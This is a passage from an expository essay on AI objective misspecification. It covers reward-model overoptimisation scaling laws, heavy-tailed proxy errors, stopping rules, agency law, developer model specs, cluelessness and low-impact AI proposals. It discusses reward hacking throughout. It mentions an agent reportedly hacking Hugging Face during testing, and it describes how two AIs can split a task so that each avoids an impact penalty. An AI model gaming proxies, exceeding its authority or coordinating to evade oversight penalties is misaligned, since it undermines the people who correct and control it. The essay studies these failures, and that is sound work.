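which is about 3.6 for n = 100. Best-of-n resembles a quantilizer, since no response becomes more than n times as likely as before and expected harm can't grow by more than a factor of n.

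Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements of what happens as drift increases. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a large reward model, which they called the gold model, played the part of human preferences. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices, optimised against those proxies, and checked the results with the gold model. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

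R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α reflects how useful the proxy is at first, and β reflects how quickly its errors outweigh that usefulness. The best-of-n score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or choosing from about 1,400 responses.

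Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it predicted results well up to n = 60,000. Proxies with more parameters or more training data gave higher gold scores, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimisation than smaller ones, and their scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

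Two results count against using KL divergence to control safety. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning made the gold score settle earlier but didn't improve it at any given KL divergence, so the penalty worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so a safe limit for one method is not a good guide to a safe limit for the other. A model can change a lot in ways that don't affect its score, and a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behaviour.

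### More recent measurements

Some developers now skip the reward model and train directly on people's choices, a method called direct preference optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that these methods also degrade at high KL divergence. It also reports that repeatedly retraining a reward model on new feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last.

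The most recent measurements come from September 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe amount of drift depends on the amount of preference data, a relationship Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. If K is the limit on KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

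√(min(log M, K)).

More drift brings more gain until the comparisons no longer contain enough information to tell good responses from ones that merely look good. Further drift is then useless or harmful, so the limit on drift should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, their formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gains, while a formula in which gains rise in proportion to the data explained 57.1 per cent. A formula using log M without the square root explained 99.0 per cent, and their statistical test couldn't distinguish it from the square-root formula for that proxy. For the larger proxies, the square-root formula did better on the test when the labels were clean.

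The returns are poor under either formula. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40 per cent. If gains were exactly proportional to √(log M), a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion to double its gains.

These experiments used no human judges, and Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed language model instead of training it. The theory also describes the height of the peak better than the fall beyond it. In the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate of true reward given the comparisons, so optimising it harder can't lower true reward on average, but real reward models make worse errors than this ideal proxy does.

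### Why the shape of the error matters

Whether a proxy merely stops helping or starts doing harm depends on how its errors are distributed. In the mildest case, which Gao and colleagues work through, the proxy is the true value plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Some of the optimisation then selects for noise, but true value keeps rising. When value and noise have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true value on average. The gold scores in their experiments eventually fell, so the errors of real reward models can't all be of this kind.

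Maier and colleagues explain that El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), who cover the worse cases, track the correlation between proxy and true goal among ever smaller groups of top-scoring candidates. If extreme errors are common enough, that correlation can turn negative.

A limit on KL divergence doesn't necessarily help. Kwa and others (2024) showed that if a proxy's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more likely than under a normal distribution, a model can stay within the limit and get very high proxy scores with no gain in true utility.

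A model can make extremely rare responses common without drifting far from the reference model, as measured by KL divergence. Suppose the reference model gives some kind of response with probability p, and the new model devotes a share s of its responses to that kind. The KL divergence is then at most s × log(1/p). If that kind of response were a million times rarer in the reference model, log(1/p) would increase by only about 14. The table uses a KL limit of 1 and compares normally distributed errors with heavy-tailed ones, where an error larger than t has a probability of 1/t³.

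| How rare the error was | Share of responses the new model can devote to it | Proxy gain, normal error | Proxy gain, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 22% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 in a million | 7.2% | 0.3 | 7.2 |
| 1 in a trillion | 3.6% | 0.3 | 362 |

If the proxy's errors are normally distributed, searching for rarer errors isn't worthwhile, because they are hardly any larger. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the search becomes more and more worthwhile, and the proxy score can rise without limit. True utility doesn't change in either case if the errors are unrelated to it, but it falls if high-scoring errors tend to damage something the proxy omits.

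In the last row, one type of response is about 36 billion times as likely under the new model as before. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 could make it at most 100 times as likely. This is because a quantilizer caps how much each action's probability can grow, whereas the KL limit applies to an average of logarithms.

Designers can't easily find out which kind of error they have. Aouad and colleagues checked about a million responses in total, a large number for an experiment, but their sample would almost certainly not have included a mistake that appears once in a trillion responses.

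Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) study correlated proxies, which tend to rise and fall with the true objective without measuring it directly, as test scores do with understanding. The correlation comes from a particular range of behaviour, so the question is how far a system can move from that behaviour before the correlation stops being useful. Basic statistics gives one answer. Measure the proxy and true utility in standard deviations under the reference model, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Then

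true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √χ²) / ρ.

Here χ² (chi-squared) is another measure of drift, the squared relative change in each response's probability, averaged over the reference model's responses. The subtracted term is the most that the uncorrelated part of the proxy could have contributed. If ρ is 0.8 and χ² is 1, that term is 0.6. A proxy gain of 0.9 then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.38, but a proxy gain of 0.5 doesn't guarantee any true gain because it is smaller than the subtracted term.

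Squaring makes this measure much more sensitive to rare responses. The model in the last row of the table has a KL divergence of at most 1 but a χ² of about 1.3 billion, so a penalty on χ² would rule it out. The guarantee still depends on knowing the correlation, which someone has to estimate by measuring true utility on at least a sample of ordinary behaviour. If an effect takes a year to appear, a sample scored the same day will give the wrong correlation.

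### Knowing when to stop

Designers can stop optimising before the proxy fails, instead of trying to limit drift. Karwowski and colleagues (2024) suggest doing this in reinforcement learning. Their geometric account of Goodhart's law, which Aouad and colleagues summarise, explains why a good proxy can suddenly turn bad. It represents everything an agent can do as a solid with flat faces, where each point stands for how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The proxy and the true objective are two directions in that space. Both scores rise as long as the agent can move freely in the proxy's direction and the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When the agent hits a face, it has to slide along it, and the new direction may lead away from the true objective.

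This gives a stopping rule for a designer who knows how far the proxy's direction could be from the direction of true utility. Suppose they differ by at most 45 degrees. Movement within 45 degrees of the proxy's direction can't lower true utility, because it is at most 90 degrees from the true direction. An agent moving along a face at 30 degrees to the proxy's direction can therefore continue safely. If it reaches a face at 60 degrees, the designer should stop it, because its movement could be 105 degrees from the true direction, and true utility might be falling.

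The rule doesn't require anyone to observe true utility, which helps when harm is slow to appear. But the designer needs a trustworthy limit on the angle, and a feature the objective doesn't mention would make that estimate wrong. A cautious designer will assume a large angle and stop early, sometimes giving up real gains.

Maier and colleagues think nobody can locate a proxy's breaking point in advance, but they still want to limit optimisation. They suggest stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting a model's capacity so that it can't optimise past a certain point. But if the breaking point is unknown, nobody can say how large the margin should be. A limit could be too loose to prevent harm, or so tight that it prevents most of the benefit.

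The remaining option is to watch the results. In what Neth calls "chill optimization", people build the best proxy available, optimise it, stop when true utility starts to fall, and then look for a better proxy. They only need to know whether things are getting better or worse, so they don't have to measure every feature or say how good things are. Neth finds this plausible for AI systems that let people switch them off and for public policy, although laws and institutions can keep a failing target in place. The approach doesn't guarantee an improvement, since true utility might fall from the first step.

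He objects that even the direction of change is hard to know. True utility depends on things people can't measure, other causes affect it too, and the effects of optimisation may arrive late.

A delay can defeat the strategy entirely, as his example shows. Starting from 3 units each of happiness and beauty, true utility went from 6.00 to 6.58, 6.00, 5.17 and 4.25 as the optimiser raised happiness. Someone who saw each result at once would stop at 6.00, just after the peak. If each result took two steps to become visible, they would see the rise to 6.58 only when true utility had already fallen to 5.17. They would first see a fall when true utility had reached 4.25, with no beauty left and nothing more for the optimiser to gain.

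## The view that agents need limits of authority and duties to others

Impact penalties, revision and mild optimisation all change what a system pursues or how hard it pursues it, but supporters of the fifth view care more about what the system may do. An accountant doesn't need to know all her client's values to know that she may file his tax return but may not sell his house or lie to the tax office for him. If an AI agent stayed within its permissions and met some basic duties to the people it affects, designers could leave a great deal out of its objective without much harm.

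### Serving an operator and serving society

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system is directly aligned if its goals are consistent with those of its operator, whatever costs the system imposes on others. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects.

In their example, Mark builds a recommendation system to raise engagement on a social network, and it also increases political polarisation. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, and the failure is one of social alignment. Asking Mark for corrections would help only in the first case.

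Harm to third parties can also hurt the principals themselves. In an invented example, 1,000 people eat out every Friday. Some have an assistant that books three tables and abandons two at the last minute, because having a choice is worth $4 to its user. Each abandoned table costs a restaurant $10, and the restaurants recover the money by raising everyone's bill equally.

| Diners with such an assistant | Rise in each diner's bill | Net result for each user | Net result for everyone else |
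|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.02 | +$3.98 | −$0.02 |
| 200 | $4 | $0 | −$4 |
| 500 | $10 | −$6 | −$10 |
| 1,000 | $20 | −$16 | (nobody left) |

Even in the last row, a user who gave up the extra bookings would lose choice worth $4 and save two cents. Each assistant is therefore serving its own user as well as it can, but all the users are worse off than if nobody had an assistant.

Social alignment doesn't require an agent to avoid all harm to others. Korinek and Balwit point out that a company that improves its product takes customers from its rivals, and that society accepts this if the competition is lawful and benefits consumers. The aim is to give harm to others its proper weight, which raises the question of who decides the weight. Condorcet observed in 1785 that a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and Kenneth Arrow later proved that no general method of combining individual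 preferences avoids such problems unless it lets one person dictate the result.

Korinek and Balwit conclude that society can offer an AI system only a partial ranking of outcomes, covering the choices on which people broadly agree. Rights are a common way to express such a ranking, since they protect certain interests and leave most other choices open. This is a reason to prefer limits over objectives, because people who would never agree on a formula for the good of society may still agree that an agent shouldn't defraud anyone.

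### How people cope with incomplete contracts

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared a misspecified objective to an incomplete contract. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every circumstance. Nobody writes one, because the parties can't foresee every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and a court can't verify some of the things they care about.

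Economists studying how to write better contracts under these limits have found a result that resembles the argument for optimising less. If an employer can measure only part of a job, strong rewards for that part will pull effort away from the rest, so a flat wage can work better than a bonus.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield put more weight on the customs and courts that surround a contract. If an employer pays a worker to carry boxes across a room and a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. Custom tells him that the job includes not breaking things, and a court would read the contract that way in a dispute. Because he can predict this judgement, he fills the gap himself and no dispute arises. A robot that has only its reward function gets none of this help. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore proposed research on how to build systems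 that can work out, as people do, which terms a community would read into an instruction.

This gives designers information about unmentioned features that they don't have to write themselves. But the worker must both know that the vase matters and have a reason to act on that knowledge. He may care about the vase or fear losing his job. An AI system could predict the community's judgement perfectly and have no reason to act on it, so researchers have to test separately whether current models follow the norms they can predict.

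### What agency law adds

Courts have spent centuries on the narrower problem of people who act for others, and the law of agency is the result. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) compare this law with how computer scientists think about agents, and find that the two agree on some points but not others.

They agree that instructions always leave things out. The legal answer is implied authority, which covers whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to need. In Riedl and Desai's example, a principal asks an agent to spend up to $100 to send a document so that it arrives by 10 a.m. The agent can use a courier for $95 or the postal service for $75. If the post has been unreliable lately, an agent who chooses the courier has probably acted within his authority. If he spends $150, he may have to pay the extra $50 himself.

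Computer scientists have paid less attention to loyalty, the duty to act only for the principal's benefit. Suppose a user asks an AI agent for a phonograph for under $500. Two sellers offer the same model, and the agent picks the more expensive one because its platform has told it to favour that seller. The user gets the phonograph within budget and never learns about the cheaper offer. Riedl and Desai say that a human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty, but the usual training goals of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness don't clearly rule it out.

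They reach the same verdict if the agent chose the more expensive seller for its commitment to ending animal cruelty, because the developer would then be pursuing its own values at the user's expense. This duty of loyalty is a problem for anyone who hopes agency law will protect outsiders. Riedl and Desai think an agent should be loyal to its principal except where that would break the law. Not showing up for a restaurant reservation is usually legal, so under this rule a loyal assistant should probably keep making the extra bookings.

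Computer scientists usually model two parties, the agent and whoever sets its objective, but agency law also covers the person the agent deals with. If an agent hides that it is acting for someone, the other party can hold the agent itself to the deal. The other party can also sue if an agent claims authority it doesn't have and this causes a loss. Riedl and Desai discuss bots that book restaurant tables and resell them. If nobody buys the booking, the restaurant loses money and may not be able to find out whom to pursue. If agents disclosed whom they represented, the restaurant could accept a booking from a regular guest's assistant and turn away a reseller.

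In the Friday example, it would also let restaurants that compared bookings see that one diner was holding three tables. Unlike most of the other remedies, it wouldn't require the assistant to predict or measure the harm, because the restaurants already know what an empty table costs them.

But agency law mainly protects people who deal with the agent. The other diners, whose bills went up, never dealt with anyone's assistant, and someone driven out of a hostile comment section hasn't made a contract with the ranking system. They would have to rely on other law, such as negligence.

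Agency law also works partly by threatening agents with penalties, and Riedl and Desai acknowledge that software can't be fined or imprisoned. The penalties have to apply to the companies and people behind it. They expect existing safeguards to catch many mistakes in online shopping, since sites ask for logins, banks refuse payments above a credit limit, and customers can reverse a charge. These safeguards seem adequate for an agent that overpays for eggs, but they are less reassuring now that, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* recalls, an OpenAI agent has hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during testing.

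### What developers now require

OpenAI added such limits to its Model Spec on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compare the assistant to a consultant who has agreed a scope of work with a client.

Under the October 2025 version, an assistant must not exceed that scope even to do the user a favour, and OpenAI adds that "no exceptions apply". It must ask for a wider scope instead. Every scope has a time limit, after which the assistant stops until the user confirms a new one. The assistant may not hack, deceive, acquire resources or create sub-agents unless the instructions authorise it. Any sub-agents must work under the same scope and obey the same orders to stop. This last rule covers sub-agents that impact penalties can miss, and applying it doesn't require measuring their effects.

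OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the ban on exceeding the scope remains. An assistant booking a business trip must first propose terms, such as a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish, and then keep to them. In an example Clubic reports about duties to outsiders, a user tells the assistant to get a $150 airline fee waived by any means, but the airline will waive it only for bereaved travellers. The assistant may not invent a death in the family. It has to report that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay.

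The rule on side effects became weaker in one respect. In 2025 it was a root-level rule, which neither users nor developers could override. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that it is now a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorisation and trade-offs. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, explains that users can explicitly override principles at that level. Thezvi regrets the change but reports an assessment by the AI model Claude Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

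That may be right about side effects on the user, who can decide to risk his own files. It is less convincing about effects on other people, because the person who can waive the rule isn't the one harmed. Other rules still protect outsiders from serious harm, and as the airline example shows, the assistant may not lie for its user. But whether the assistant avoids smaller harms, like that of an abandoned table, seems to depend more than before on what the user wants.

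The revision also includes an instruction for models to follow relevant social norms, Infobae reports. This is close to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's proposal, since the model would use those norms to fill gaps in its instructions.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, covers the treatment of outsiders more directly. It lists "not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf" among the standards of a good professional that Claude should meet. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. This is a workable compromise between loyalty and care for others, and a well-mannered human negotiator behaves in much the same way.

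Under the constitution, Claude should also hold harm it does directly to a higher standard than harm that happens through other people's free choices, and be more careful about actions nobody asked for than about actions on instruction. Most people judge each other this way. For example, a locksmith who teaches a class is less to blame for a burglary than the student who commits it. But a lower standard for harm that happens through others' choices gives less protection against cascades. When friendly commenters leave a site because others have left, every round of departures after the first happens through somebody's free choice.

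### Agents that count other people's prospects

Parand Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tried to put consideration for others into the reward itself in *Be Considerate* (2022). Their agent receives, besides its own reward, an amount that depends on how well others can expect to do in the world it leaves behind. Leaving out discounting,

total reward = α₁ × own reward + α₂ × others' expected future reward.

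The agent receives the second term when it finishes its task. α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to itself and to others. If α₂ is 0, it is an ordinary self-centred agent, and if α₁ is 0, it works entirely for others. The agent doesn't need to know exactly what the others want, because it can average over a set of possibilities, weighting each by its probability.

Unlike attainable utility preservation, this method includes other people's prospects in the agent's reward. The chemical plant's controller would therefore lose reward if people had to abandon the surrounding town, and gain reward if it left them better off. In gridworld experiments, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues varied the weights and produced behaviour that ranged from self-centred to selfless.

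In the Friday diners example, suppose an assistant gives its user and the restaurants equal weight. Two extra bookings bring the user $4 and cost the restaurants $20 if both tables stay empty, so the assistant makes only one booking. If the user's weight, α₁, is 1, any weight on the restaurants, α₂, above 0.2 would lead to the same choice.

But the assistant has to know that the tables will stay empty. If it thinks each has a probability p of finding another customer, the expected loss is $20 × (1 − p), which is less than $4 when p is above 0.8. An assistant that learned its estimate when few people had such assistants might put p at 0.9, which could have been accurate then. Once hundreds of assistants abandon tables on the same evening, there won't be enough late customers to fill them. If the assistant still uses 0.9, it will keep harming the restaurants even though it sincerely weighs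 their interests.

Designers must also decide whose prospects to count. An agent that gave full weight to every business it affected would stop its owner from competing, even though the society Korinek and Balwit describe permits competition. If the agent adds up everyone's prospects, one person's large gain can outweigh another's ruin. A designer could tell the agent to look after whoever would do worst, but then a single person with extreme demands could control what it does. Rights avoid some of these problems by protecting certain interests regardless of the total.

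### Permissions have gaps too

The people who write an agent's permissions are often the same people who couldn't specify its objective completely, and they will leave things out of the permissions too. An optimiser is free to sacrifice any feature that its objective omits. But if an agent may take only the actions on a list, forgetting to list one usually makes the agent less useful instead of causing damage.

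An advantage of limiting an agent's authority is that people can do it without understanding their own values very well. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* considers an agent that makes a purchase by mistake. The deployer could have required explicit approval for every action, and the user could have refused to give the agent authority to buy things, both without a theory of what the user wants.

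The advantage shrinks because permissions usually name actions, while the harm comes from their effects. A list can say that the agent may send emails, but emails can have a very wide range of effects. In the earlier video site example, the company had presumably authorised the system to change its ranking, so the system was within its authority when it made the change that damaged the comment section. Russell's hypothetical machine for the oceans might also have permission to run chemical reactions. Listing forbidden effects instead would be as hard as specifying the objective completely.

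An agent can ask for approval when it is unsure. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the assistant suggests archiving them so that the user can get them back. This works because the user is the one who would suffer from a mistake. But a user asked to approve two extra restaurant bookings has no reason to refuse, because the harm falls on others.

OpenAI also warns that an agent's scope of authority can be too narrow. People who must confirm every trivial step get used to confirming everything, so their approval no longer protects anyone. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should default to inaction when two root-level rules conflict, but inaction is no safer here than it was as a baseline for impact penalties.

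### Harm that no single agent causes

The Friday diners are a harder case for this view than a badly written permission. Every assistant stays within its scope, and each adds only two cents to any one person's bill, a harm too small for any sensible permission to mention. A duty not to cause serious harm wouldn't apply either, because the assistants cause serious harm only in total, not individually.

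Korinek and Balwit give a real example of rules that worked only because acting was expensive. When surveillance took a lot of labour, governments used it on a few important targets, and a law against mass surveillance would have been redundant. AI systems can now watch people cheaply and at scale, so the old rules permit far more than their makers intended.

Something similar could happen to the customs that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield rely on. People developed them for agents who get tired, work slowly and can be in only one place. Few people ever had the patience to book three tables every week, so custom hardly covers it. An AI system that understood the existing norms perfectly might find none against it.

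Korinek and Balwit expect new capabilities to require new social norms, some of which would apply directly to AI systems and not only to their operators. They also suggest taxes on harmful activities that are too useful to ban. In the Friday example, a fee of more than $2 for each abandoned table would stop the extra bookings, because two fees would exceed the $4 that the choice is worth to the user. The fee would work even if the assistants took no account of restaurants' interests and had no information about how many other assistants there were.

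A fee seems the most promising answer to harms that add up, but whoever sets it then faces the same problem. Korinek and Balwit say that we can't judge whether an AI system is socially aligned without knowing its impacts, and that an operator may not know about a harm or have much reason to look for it. They suggest impact assessments like those that governments require before a motorway or airport is built.

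A duty of care requires the same knowledge of how harm spreads, because nobody can owe a duty to prevent every remote consequence of what they do. The American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that someone is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a precaution that would have stopped the trouble in the comment section costs 20. If each round's harm is 0.9 times the last, the harm over 30 rounds comes to 9.6, and the company could reasonably skip the precaution. If each round's harm is 1.1 times the last, the total is 164.5, and the company owes its commenters the precaution.

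## Whether spreading effects can be predicted or measured

Learned Hand's test for carelessness requires an estimate of the harm before it happens. Impact penalties need a similar estimate, and designers who plan to correct a system later need to know how soon its side effects could spread too far for them to correct. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can make such estimates for any action. AI researchers have mostly looked for ways around the problem, such as describing the world so coarsely that tiny disturbances are left out, or tracking one quantity that most serious harm would reduce.

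### Cluelessness

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued against consequentialism, the theory that an action's consequences settle whether it is right, on the grounds that we have almost no idea what the overall consequences of our actions will be. As MIT's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* explain his argument, actions that affect which people come into existence have massive consequences that nobody can trace, and a great many ordinary actions lead to actions of that kind. The consequences we can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total.

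The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives the example of someone who helps an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of both their journeys, and of the journeys of people they delay on the way. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds' delay is enough to change which child they conceive. Everything that child does is then a consequence of helping the old lady, and much of it will matter more than one safe crossing.

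Earlier philosophers had hoped that such effects would fade like ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that an action changes more identities in each generation, not fewer. The effects won't cancel out either. If n independent effects are each worth +1 or −1 with equal probability, the average size of their sum is about

0.8 × √n,

which grows without limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an action brings a known benefit of 5 and also has 10,000 effects of this kind. They will typically add up to about 80 in one direction or the other, so the chance that the action turns out well overall is only about 52 per cent.

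The action is still worth 5 on average, and Greaves's answer to Lenman relies on this. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which refusing to help her leads to one. Someone who gives both stories the same probability can ignore them when comparing the two options.

Lenman objected that this reasoning depends on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when the evidence favours none of them. Applied without restriction, the rule contradicts itself. For example, someone will take a book with a single-coloured cover from a shelf, and you know nothing else about it. The probability that it's red is a half if the options are "red" and "not red", but much lower if the options are all the possible colours. Greaves accepts this but thinks it rules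 out only careless uses of the principle. Doctors rely on something like it whenever they interpret a medical trial, because the statistics have to start from some neutral assumption. An earlier reply to Lenman, *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), concedes that nobody can defend the principle independently, but argues that practical reasoning can't do without it.

Greaves thinks a harder problem arises when there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them, which she calls complex cluelessness. Her main example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Evaluators count the young children it saves. But saving children also changes the size of the future population, and the effects of that change could outweigh the direct benefit. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Unlike the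 two stories about the dictator, these arguments aren't mirror images of each other, so the principle of indifference doesn't apply.

She explores the idea that people in this position should hold a set of probability estimates instead of settling on one. A liberal rule permits an action unless some alternative does better on every estimate in the set, while a restrictive rule permits it only if no alternative does better on any of them.

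*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. If that's right, it is a problem even for someone deciding whether to help the old lady, and for anyone who wants to leave butterfly effects out of an impact measure.

### Accidents and tendencies

AI systems have indirect effects of both kinds. An assistant that sends an email a second early may change next year's weather, but nobody has reason to expect worse weather rather than better. Greaves's argument seems right for effects like this, and designers can ignore them.

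The harms that worry designers seem more like the bednet case. A ranking system that makes comments more hostile might drive friendly people away or prompt moderators to step in, and there is some reason to expect either. If the harm's growth factor could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, the net result of the earlier ranking change after 30 rounds could be anywhere from 3.0 to −4.6. Greaves's liberal rule would permit the company either to make the change or to keep the current ranking, while her restrictive rule would permit neither.

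At scale, these tendencies matter more than accidents. In the invented figures below, each decision has an unforeseen effect of +1 or −1. If the chance of harm is 50.5 per cent, each decision does 0.01 units of harm on average.

| Number of decisions | Typical total if good and bad are equally likely | Average harm from the slight tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 798 | 10,000 |

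A single person can reasonably ignore a tilt this small, but a company whose system makes a million decisions a day can't.

Unlike Greaves's donor, the company can also test for the tilt by making the change for some users, chosen at random, and comparing them with the rest. In this example, about 40,000 decisions would be enough to tell the tilt from chance, provided someone can see the effect of each one. Many cases of complex cluelessness about AI systems may therefore be ordinary ignorance that an experiment could reduce.

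Experiments that compare two groups work less well for cascades, because the groups affect each other. If hostile comments under half the videos drive people off the site, those people also stop commenting under the other half. Both halves get worse, so the comparison understates the harm. A month-long experiment will also miss any effects that appear after the month ends.

### Comparing worlds with and without the AI

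Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, looked for a definition of impact that would exclude accidents but include catastrophes. They compare the world in which someone switches the AI on with the world in which nobody ever does. To make the second world possible, they imagine sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal gets through. Like later impact measures, theirs subtracts a weighted penalty from the AI's task score. The penalty, R, measures how far the world given X differs from the world given not-X.

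The worlds with and without an AI's action always differ at the level of atoms, and the differences grow. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI makes breakfast on election day for an unpredictable voter. He votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because he ate apricots instead of biscuits, and his vote decides the election. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want this to count as a high impact, since many other small things could have swung an election that close. They want the penalty to depend on what the AI could have predicted. If it gave Alice a 50 per cent chance whatever it served, the breakfast made no difference to the probabilities. If it knew that apricots would win her the election, serving them raised her chance from 50 per cent to nearly 100, and the penalty should reflect that increase.

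They also describe the world coarsely, by a long list of varied facts. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds that match on every item count as the same world. Armstrong and Levinstein expect to need millions or billions of items, in the hope that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them. Nobody has to measure the items, because the AI only estimates how their probabilities change. One version of the penalty is

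R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | not-X)|,

where V is a complete list of values and the maximum is over all possible lists.

This version would miss some large changes. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no items, and without the AI each is like the toss of a fair coin. Each of the roughly one million possible lists then has a probability of about one in a million. If the AI completely determined one item, it would double the probability of half the lists and rule out the others, so R would be only about one in a million. If it determined all 20, R would be close to 1. The formula would therefore detect an AI that had taken over the world but not one that had done much more limited damage. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer formulas might work too. For example, half the sum of all the differences would give 0.5 when the AI determined one item.

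Lindner and colleagues doubt that coarse descriptions help much in chaotic surroundings, because small disturbances eventually change even coarse facts such as the weather. An advanced system might also predict better if it changed how it describes the world, but its designers would lose control over how coarse the description was. They think sensitivity matters less when only unusual actions trigger it. For example, preventing a robot from firing a weapon interferes with its work much less than preventing it from moving.

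Armstrong and Levinstein raise another difficulty themselves. People may report and discuss the mere fact that an AI did something useful, and this could influence economic policy or later AI research. An AI that can predict this might have only two options, doing nothing or having a large impact. *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel's 2023 review of such proposals, still describes a formal definition of low impact as elusive.

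### Two AIs and an asteroid

A penalty on each AI's own impact can miss the combined effect of several AIs. Armstrong and Levinstein use this gap to get a large effect that people want. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser can deflect it if aimed correctly. One AI, Alice, calculates the horizontal coordinate, and another, Bob, calculates the vertical one. Each AI's objective counts only worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so supplying one correct coordinate changes almost nothing and incurs almost no penalty. Because both AIs are actually on, the laser receives both coordinates and hits the asteroid.

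The trick fails if the AIs can see each other, as two robots might. Each would then have to act as if the other were off while watching it work, and Armstrong and Levinstein say the results would be undefined.

They acknowledge that a series of low-impact AIs could produce a large harm in the same way. They propose making each AI indifferent to the others' existence and output, which should stop it from doing its share of a harmful plan because it expects other AIs to do theirs. They call this a patch for one problem that doesn't guarantee safety from others.

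But the proposed patch doesn't seem to help when harms simply add up. A restaurant assistant that ignored all the others would judge its two abandoned tables as if no one else had abandoned any, and would find a harm of two cents per diner. Alice and Bob can deflect the asteroid only because they ignore each other in this way, so the patch resembles the condition that let their two small impacts add up to a large one.

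### A game in which disturbances spread

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built a test environment for side effects that spread on their own. It uses the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which every square of a grid is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. At each step:

- a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life;
- a living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbours dies;
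- every other cell stays as it is.

An agent moves around the grid and can add or remove living cells next to it. It earns three points for each new cell on a blue target square and one for each unwanted red cell it removes. It earns nothing for green patterns, which are often fragile. Some levels contain spawners, which keep creating yellow cells at random. The agent freezes the eight cells around it, so it can wreck a moving pattern just by approaching.

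To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley rerun the level without the agent for the same number of steps. Comparing one state from each run would be unfair on boards that keep changing, so they record 1,000 further states of each run and calculate how often each square held a green cell. The score is the smallest total change needed to turn one average pattern into the other, where moving a cell d squares counts as tanh(d/5), which is 0.20 for one square and 0.76 for five, and adding or removing a cell counts as 1. The score is zero if nothing on the board is random and the agent has left the green patterns alone.

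Agents were trained to earn points and tested on 100 levels of each type. With no penalty for side effects, they did between 27 and 35 per cent of the possible damage to green patterns on the four main tasks. Side effects fell by 30 to 50 per cent early in training as the agents learned to focus on their goals, but further training did not reduce them any more.

A simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state produced a trade-off. These results are for removing red cells on boards with spawners, and the highest possible value is 1.

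| Penalty weight | Task performance | Damage to green patterns | Disruption of yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
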